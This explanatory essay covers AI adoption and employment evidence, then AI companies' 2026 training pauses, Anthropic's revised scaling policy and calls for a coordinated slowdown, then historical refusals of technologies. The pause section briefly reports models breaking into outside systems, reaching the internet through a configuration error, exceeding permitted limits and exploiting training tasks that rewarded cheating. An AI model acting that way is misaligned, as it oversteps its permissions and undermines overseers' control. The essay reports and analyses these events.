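The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by American firms. Every two weeks, it goes to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). According to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results by the consultant Kent Applied, 24.6 percent of firms with employees had used AI in the previous two weeks in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3 percent in early November 2025.

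Older figures from the same survey are much lower because the bureau used to ask a narrower question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) put adoption under that question at around 9 percent in mid-2025. The bureau then began asking whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions", which is largely why AI use appears to nearly double in a few months when the two series are joined.

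The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI". The first two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

Small changes in these figures are easy to overinterpret. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling at large companies. As measured by the broader question, use by firms with at least 250 employees then rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October.

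A firm counts as an AI user whether it runs its warehouse with AI or has used it to write a single advertisement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, gives more detail on how firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those that used it, 57 percent did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66 percent used it only to augment people's work. Just 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

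However, firms that used AI in more of their functions, or invested more in it, were also more likely to have cut jobs. After accounting for these differences between firms, the researchers found no significant link between workers' use of AI in their tasks and job cuts. The correlation can't show that AI caused the cuts, but it should worry anyone who takes comfort from the 2 percent, since most firms still use AI in few functions and invest little in it.

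*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey that asked about AI agents. In organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent of respondents said they were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds that the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. It also reports that scaling was uncommon in any single function, at 12 percent in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing.

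Only 37 percent of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said AI had any effect on their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39 percent in the previous survey, according to IT Brief Australia. These figures are based on managers' impressions and don't measure how large the effect was. Still, a firm that had replaced much of its staff with cheap software would probably have noticed an effect on its profit.

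### From more code to more software

Programmers took up AI early and need no licence to practise, so software should be one of the first fields where AI replaces people. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using their public activity and Microsoft's internal records of which AI tools they used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

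The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, a synchronous agent writes and edits code alongside the developer, and an asynchronous agent works on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting them, as a multiple of what developers would otherwise have produced.

| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
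| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Excluding asynchronous agents, the study found that commits rose by 140 percent, nearly five times the 30 percent rise in releases. People usually quote a 180 percent rise in commits, but that figure includes asynchronous agents, so comparing it with the rise in releases slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents, which can't release software themselves.

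Demirer and his co-authors attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, half the value Korinek and Suh assumed for the whole economy. With two equally important inputs, an unlimited amount of one would raise output by only about 26 percent at this elasticity, compared with 100 percent at 0.5.

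This is some of the best direct evidence for the weak-link argument. But a count of releases doesn't measure how much each release contains, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly. They also had little information about software that companies build for their own use.

The researchers also counted new applications in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps became more common from mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share found almost no audience. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, point out that consumer apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention. The benefits of cheap code may be larger for software that doesn't, such as a hospital's internal scheduling program, which the researchers couldn't observe.

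### Young workers and the jobs employers didn't fill

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs that AI was replacing workers, using records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's ratings of how easily a language model could automate their tasks.

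Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group it grew by about 4 percent, so there was no mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other three groups. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

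Employers did this mainly by hiring less. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before, and base pay hardly changed. Hiring less still counts as replacement if AI does the work that new hires would have done. It is harder to notice than layoffs because firms don't announce decisions not to hire graduates.

The most suggestive evidence about the cause comes from what people ask AI to do. The AI company Anthropic classifies requests to its chatbot Claude by whether they hand over a task or seek help with it. In occupations where people handed over more tasks, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew more slowly, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in such use. The association weakened steadily with age. Requests for help weren't linked to slower growth, and among workers over 40 they were associated with slightly faster growth.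 A general slump wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

The case against AI as the main cause is also substantial. The next table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, at firms that ADP had served since January 2018. Each row shows how far growth in the most exposed fifth fell behind after the researchers adjusted for another possible cause.

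| Adjustment | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | 17.3 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and degrees together | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and education explains about half. With all three adjustments together, the remainder is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It isn't clear whether to adjust for education. The adjustment is correct if disrupted schooling during the pandemic left graduates less prepared, but it hides part of AI's effect if AI replaces graduates because it is good at what colleges teach.

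Part of the fall also reversed an earlier boom. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and then lost about 30. The first 13 points lost returned them roughly to where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The other 17 came after November 2022, and a fading pandemic boom can't explain them.

The size of the national effect is the weakest part of the finding. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, says that the two sources differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, and that recent changes to the survey's weights explain part of the difference. ADP's sample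 also includes few very small firms, so some young people may have found work in places it doesn't cover.

Lambert and Schindler offer remote work as a rival explanation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss at length. They found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. This is plausible, since managers who rarely meet new employees may find it harder to train them and so decide to hire experienced people instead.

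The Stanford team repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of new hires. But Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and had identified junior staff by role, not by age as the payroll study did. The Stanford team's better reply is that even among jobs that people can't do from home, such as receptionist and bank teller, young people's employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. Remote work is unlikely to be the reason, though online banking might be for tellers.

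Employers' accounts are consistent with slower hiring and few dismissals. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of firms that had joined a Goldman Sachs business programme. Of those using AI, 84 percent reported no change in their workforce, 6 percent had reduced it and 5 percent had added positions. Owners who join such programmes are not typical, but they are probably as likely as anyone to have found savings.

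For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

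### Radiologists

Radiology is the longest-running test of whether AI replaces people whose work it can do. Ten years after Hinton predicted that radiologists had five years left, American hospitals still compete to hire them, and official forecasters expect their numbers to grow. This is strong evidence against the idea that a profession disappears once software can do its best-known task as well as its members can.

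The radiology case is weaker evidence about whether the work itself resists automation, because regulations and insurance policies also protect radiologists. Both the choice view and the continued-work view predict what happened in radiology. Testing one against the other requires an occupation with the same kind of exposure to AI but few legal barriers.

### Software engineers

Software engineering comes close to being a field where AI can do people's work. In February 2026, the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). Four months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay arguing that AI had not replaced engineers and would not.

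Three rounds of layoffs made headlines in 2026. Block, a payments company, announced 4,000 cuts, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. Later reporting described a firm under heavy financial pressure that had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs and said AI was writing 65 percent of its new code, but an activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs, the press blamed AI, but the chief executive denied that it had played any part.

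Companies seem to blame AI for layoffs when they speak to investors but leave it off official forms. New York State asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none said yes. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. In one survey, 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial problems.

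Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms may under-report AI on these forms. They also say that AI affects employment mostly by slowing hiring, which is a bigger problem for the forms as evidence, because a form about layoffs would miss nearly all of that effect. The filings are good evidence against claims of mass layoffs but almost no evidence about replacement in general.

Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of American coders, a group they defined broadly by skills, was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than expected without AI. Three years at that rate would leave the occupation about 9 percent smaller than it would have been. The method doesn't capture self-employment, so some of the missing coders may have started their own businesses. Even so, the effect is sizeable for an occupation used as evidence that AI doesn't replace people.

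Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the continued growth to the deciding and checking that AI leaves to people. They say that writing code was never the bottleneck, and cite a 2019 paper in which estimates of the share of developers' time spent on coding range from 9 to 61 percent, depending on the study. Making coding instant would raise output by about a tenth if coding takes 9 percent of the time, but would raise it to more than two and a half times its old level if coding takes 61 percent. In the second case, the number of engineers would depend on how much more software customers wanted.

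They expect customers to want a lot more software. Mechanised farms needed fewer workers because people eat only so much, however cheap food gets. By contrast, the amount of software in the world has grown about a millionfold since the 1950s, and the number of programmers has grown with it. The expectation is reasonable, but it also depends on the new software being useful to someone, and the app marketplaces are not encouraging.

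Supervising agents takes real work, at least for now. In recorded sessions that open-source developers volunteered to share, only 44 percent of the code agents wrote ended up in what the developers saved. They asked for help understanding existing code more often than for new code. These volunteers may not be typical, as the essay says.

The essay argues that even if the technical obstacles disappeared, societies could still choose to keep people accountable for software through norms, law and policy. The "won't" in its title therefore rests partly on a political choice, and the continued-work view relies on the choice view where its own case is weakest.

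One reader replied to the essay that demand for junior engineers was falling dramatically, and that in five years there wouldn't be enough senior ones to decide and deliver, because juniors learn by doing the work that agents now do. Kulveit and colleagues call this process anticipatory disinvestment, and there is some evidence of it beyond software. The essay cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large cuts in headcount in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had done so because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right to treat this as a sign that executives believe the hype, but those jobs have still been cut.

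### Customer service

Customer service looks more vulnerable than either of the other two. The work is mostly text and speech, much of it follows a script, and employers don't need permission to automate it. Payroll data only partly support this. A chart of employment from 2021 to 2026 by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, shows a decline among young customer service representatives, while employment of older ones held steady or grew.

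Klarna's promise to rehire customer-service staff is the best-known reversal of a decision to replace workers with AI. Klarna might have kept using AI for the work if the system had handled unusual requests better, so the case does not prove that customers want human beings.

In the PYMNTS survey, 23 percent of small businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a human to do the work, and 14 percent now earned money fixing what AI had produced. Imas would expect the share gaining such customers to grow. The repair work may be temporary, since it depends on AI continuing to make mistakes that customers will pay to correct.

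People can also lose their jobs because of AI that doesn't do their work. Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answered one another's questions, both laid off workers after chatbots reduced demand for what they offered. Frequent AI users in the PYMNTS survey estimated that they saved the equivalent of 16 percent of revenue by using AI instead of outside help, and lost 7 percent because their own customers did the same. A survey of one firm's headcount would not show the revenue that outside providers lose when the firm uses AI instead.

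### Telling a delay from a limit

The evidence so far fits both a slow start to full automation and a permanent limit on it. A few specific measurements would be more useful for telling which is happening than further years of the same figures.

One way to test whether human judgment will keep limiting AI's gains is to track how much of them reaches the final product. The effects that Demirer and colleagues report imply that autocomplete raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, while synchronous agents raised commits by roughly another 70 percent and releases by another 20 percent. In both generations of tools, the gain in releases was a little over a quarter of the gain in commits. That fraction should rise as the tools improve if only slow adoption or clumsy tools are holding releases back, but stay about the same if human judgment is a lasting weak link. Two generations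 are too few to settle the question, but anyone with access to the same records could repeat the calculation for the next one.

New companies of the kind Mounk described, organised around AI from the start, offer another comparison because they have no established practices to change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that such start-ups are leaner and employ more senior and more technical people. If they grow as large as established competitors with a fraction of the staff, the older firms' caution is only delaying the replacement of workers. But the limit on replacement is probably real if the start-ups begin hiring in the usual numbers once they have customers to answer to.

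AI companies are the extreme case, since they get the newest models first and employ people who know how to use them. The share of their code that AI writes is a poor measure of replacement, because the companies report it themselves and writing code is only part of the job. The number of engineers and researchers they need for each new model would be more informative, particularly if outsiders could check it.

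Whether the gap spreads to older workers also matters. The Stanford researchers suspect that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, and complements the tacit knowledge that people gain through practice. If that division lasts, workers in their thirties and forties should remain safe, although the next generation will still need someone to give them practice. If AI is only learning codified knowledge first, the decline should spread to older workers. The researchers plan to update their main results every month.

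Finally, if the remaining human tasks are true bottlenecks, employers should be bidding up pay for the people who can do them. So far, base pay has changed little with AI exposure for either young or experienced workers. But the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs, and salaries tend to adjust slowly. A lasting rise in pay for experienced engineers, with no fall in their numbers, would be strong evidence for the continued-work view, while a fall in their pay as AI took over more of their work would be strong evidence against it.

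## Whether companies and governments can hold back when rivals do not

If people decide what AI does, the companies that build it should be able to slow down when they think they should. In the example of the two insurers, neither could afford to be careful unless a government fined its rival. Anthropic described its own position similarly in February 2026. But by the end of September, both Anthropic and its main competitor, OpenAI, had stopped some of their work.

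### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became able, for example, to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the most demanding part, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards aren't ready.

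The policy influenced Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer.

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, drops the promise to pause. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic argues that the risk depends on what every leading developer does, and that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It has therefore turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it will follow only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards it already had.

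Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but more powerful models appear before such studies end. A single company may also be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research institute, describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible". That standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers.

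Anthropic would have both of these problems, and be just as unsure about its models, even if it had no rivals. But without rivals it could stop and wait for the results of the trial or for better security, and it thinks it can't do that now.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. The original policy let Anthropic relax its rules in an extreme emergency, and the second version let it do so if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company had given up the option to relax its rules.

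Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, partly because the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But the promise had some force, because breaking it would have attracted scrutiny and keeping it would have shown everyone that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. They also point out that if the problem is a lack of coordination, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it was.

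Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, extended the argument to the whole industry in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May, which he published in *Import AI 458* (2026). Clark said that slowing AI down would probably be a good thing if it gave humanity more time to prepare. Without a coordinated global slowdown, however, he expected companies and countries to keep competing. He also described his colleagues trying to work out how to get out of the way of AI systems, because people often slowed the systems down. He didn't discuss whether one company might slow down on its own, as OpenAI did within three months.

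### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic have each described the work they stopped over the summer, OpenAI in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers OpenAI's pause in September. Most of the work the two companies stopped was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

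| | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, April** | Changes to its training tasks and the software that runs them | About a month | Testing and repair of existing tasks |
| **OpenAI, summer** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Some research, under tighter security |
| **OpenAI, summer** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
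| **Anthropic, August** | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Other training |
| **OpenAI, September** | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security testing by AI agents |

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. On 7 August it also slowed the release of a new model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking abilities had reached a critical level. Astra had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. According to a White House official, OpenAI told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

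OpenAI wrote that the new precautions involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of computers, the company could therefore do only about 83 percent as much of that work as before. Over a year, this is equivalent to losing two months of work, far longer than the pause itself.

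OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it. 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company released a new model on 12 August. Two days later, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Even so, OpenAI doesn't seem to have fallen behind. By mid-September it was rolling out Astra to a limited group of users, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, still ranked OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies the rest would struggle to catch.

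Pausing may also have benefited OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would otherwise have left. If he is right, competition for staff pushed the company towards caution, against the pressure to compete for customers.

Anthropic's August pause followed the discovery that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers. The pause was probably in effect when the company said it didn't need to pause its most capable models. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the pause was smaller than OpenAI's.

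The freeze in April is more interesting because Anthropic didn't yet know of any break-in. Anthropic had been producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and some of the tasks rewarded cheating. During the freeze it flagged more than a tenth of the tasks for repair. That spring it also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. So companies don't always wait until they've caused harm to stop. But better training tasks and better security also improve the product, so the freeze is weak evidence that Anthropic would make a sacrifice.

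OpenAI's September pause began after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September. Anthropic released a new model two days later (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

OpenAI resumed training with its most capable models cut off from the internet. AI agents testing its defences had found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave training some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Two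 close rivals therefore accepted similar restrictions without an agreement, even though a former OpenAI researcher had warned that cutting AI data centres off completely would be costly.

Outsiders had little chance of following the pause as it happened. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* appeared on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate the safety of AI systems, had found other weaknesses at OpenAI earlier in the year and had not verified the repairs. A competitor willing to hold back only while OpenAI did would have had to trust OpenAI's own account of whether it was still pausing.

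OpenAI made a larger sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it gave up sales as well as time. The company had planned a public release in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was permitted to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. However, OpenAI still had the original Astra to sell, and businesses might not have trusted a model with that fault for long.

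### Asking rivals to slow down too

By mid-August, people across the industry had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi describes it as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, which falls short of calling for one. Axios reported that all the leading companies had signed it. Anthropic said only that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed, which commits the company to less than a company signature would.

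On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. But he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. That is much longer than the pauses in the table, which lasted only weeks, though he said he was not proposing to halt training.

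Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check whether the companies keep their commitments. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to giving evaluators this access.

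Evaluators could help companies trust one another, though they wouldn't slow anything down by themselves. In the earlier example of two AI companies, each raced only if it thought its rival was likely enough to race too, and reliable reports from inside the rival could make that seem less likely. Such reports would make no difference if AI companies, like the insurers, gained by cutting corners whatever their rivals did.

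Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic, Amodei's company, is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company would benefit from a slowdown that preserved the ranking. But it is also in the best position to slow down alone, and Anthropic says in version 3.0 of its policy that it will adopt stronger safeguards if it has a clear lead. If Karpf is right that Anthropic is ahead, it has less need than any of its rivals to wait for an agreement.

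The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the replies to Amodei. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him the same day and promised evaluators the same access. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace.

Amodei had asked for waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver to begin, but he was talking about evaluators and shared safety standards. An agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, so both men could be right.

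ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model. Delaying a model works if the company can find the danger before release. Anthropic has admitted that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as its models later showed, and says one reason it wants coordination is that the science is immature.

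### Two governments that don't want to slow down

Amodei's plan needs the support of governments, and the two most important ones showed little interest in it. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

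Neither response shows that the government concerned could not hold back. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead. If so, the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead, and Trump is choosing not to. China is in a harder position, because an agreement that froze both countries where they stood would leave it permanently second. It would probably want something in return, such as access to American chips.

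On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel can prevent a misunderstanding without slowing either side down. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, for example, operated throughout the later arms race. The day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

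On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that its provisions include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These overlap with Amodei's proposal for evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that breaks it pays no fine, and the insurers dropped their reviewers even though they faced a small one.

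### Whether a company could stop for longer

The events of 2026 can be read in two ways. One is that companies can stop when they choose. OpenAI paused twice while its rivals were releasing models and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it remained one of the leaders. The other is that companies stop briefly, usually after something has gone wrong, and ask for coordination because they can't do more alone. The second reading fits the length of the pauses, Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise and most of what Amodei wrote.

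Good evidence shows that a leading company can stop for a few weeks. That matters in an emergency, but it is a fairly easy test of whether a company can hold back when rivals do not. If downloadable models are months behind, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate, a leader that stops for 11 days is in little danger from most competitors. Its main concern is the other leader, and in August and September both had similar problems to fix.

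The companies were also repairing faults in their own systems, and they decided for themselves when the repairs were good enough. A carmaker that stops production to fix faulty brakes hasn't shown that it would stop selling a popular car because there were too many cars on the road. Amodei's request is closer to asking a carmaker to stop selling the popular car, since he wants companies to improve their models more slowly even when they have no particular fault to repair.

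Companies' statements about their own limits are weaker evidence than their actions, because a company that says it can't stop alone has an excuse for not trying. The claim could still be true, and Freedman expects market pressure to affect how long efforts at restraint last. But no leading company has yet tested the claim with a long pause.

The most useful evidence would come from a company that withheld a model it could sell for about six months while its rivals released equally capable ones. If it kept most of its customers, staff and investors, companies would have much more freedom to hold back than Anthropic claims. If it lost them, or released the model early under pressure, competition would be the real limit. GPT-6.1 Astra could become such a test if OpenAI repairs it and still withholds it.

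Evaluators inside several companies would make another test possible. If a lack of coordination stops companies from slowing down, their pauses should get longer once they can check on one another and governments allow them to make agreements. If they still carry on at the same speed, something else was stopping them from slowing down, most likely the money they expect to make.

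## Whether societies have refused, limited or reversed technologies

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, but societies have held back other technologies for decades. Those older cases are better evidence of whether people can refuse a useful technology and what they lose by refusing it.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why technologies are hard to control. People could easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because the technology has often become part of the "whole economics and social fabric" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Scholars call this the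 Collingridge dilemma.

Collingridge's examples included the car. A city in 1900 could have kept most cars out for very little money, but nobody knew what exhaust would do to the air. In the 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that car exhaust caused the smog over Los Angeles, but by then much of the city had been built around driving.

Los Angeles cleaned up much of its air without giving up cars, because regulators changed what came out of the exhaust. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, draws on about forty years of such cases to argue that the dilemma makes control harder but seldom impossible. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting a known pollutant, so regulators needn't wait decades to understand the harm. Where nobody can calculate the danger precisely, as with a nuclear reactor, a few expert organisations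 may run all the equipment, and they can build in several layers of protection.

According to the article, control has been much harder when the harm depends on how people use a versatile tool, or when one name, such as "AI", covers many different technologies. A law against "AI" would cover spam filters as well as autonomous weapons, while a law against one type of system might miss a close substitute.

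Collingridge also suggested ways to make technologies easier to control once they are established. Genus and Stirling stress his advice to keep options open, for example by relying on many small units instead of a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure. A health service that followed this advice while letting software read its scans would keep paying to train some radiologists.

### Five attempts at refusal

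In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists valuable technologies that she thinks people have slowed down or avoided for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, nuclear energy and genetically modified food. The table adds supersonic passenger flight and the Luddites' resistance to textile machinery.

| Technology | Who refused, and how | How complete and lasting | What it cost |
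|---|---|---|---|
| **Human reproductive cloning** | Dozens of governments, by law, and most scientists, by professional norms | Nearly complete. Nobody has confirmed a birth in the 30 years since Dolly the sheep | Little that anyone can measure |
| **Nuclear power** | Italy and Germany, by closing their reactors; the United States, by costly safety rules | Partial. France gets most of its electricity from reactors | Billions of dollars a year, and deaths from dirtier fuels |
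| **Supersonic passenger flight** | The US Congress, by ending funding in 1971, and US regulators, by banning flights over land in 1973 | Partial. Concorde crossed the Atlantic until 2003, and in 2025 President Trump ordered an end to the ban | Journeys that take about twice as long |
| **Genetically modified crops** | European governments, by withholding approval and by national bans | Europe grows very little, but imports large amounts as animal feed | Higher costs for some farmers and slower crop research |
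| **Textile machinery** | English textile workers, by breaking machines | Failed within a few years | Hangings and transportation for the machine-breakers |

Human cloning is the most complete refusal of the five. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that WIRED magazine routinely argued between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was the future and everyone should get used to it. No global treaty bans it, and the United States has no federal law against it. Grace notes that countries have held back from cloning and genetically altering people without any explicit agreement, although she thinks these practices would make them more competitive. Authorities in China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

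But human cloning was easy to give up. Most people who want children have other ways to have them, and the method is still dangerous. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned two monkeys, after placing 79 embryos in surrogate mothers. The case shows that countries can hold back without a treaty, but it gives little evidence of whether they would do so if that meant a large sacrifice.

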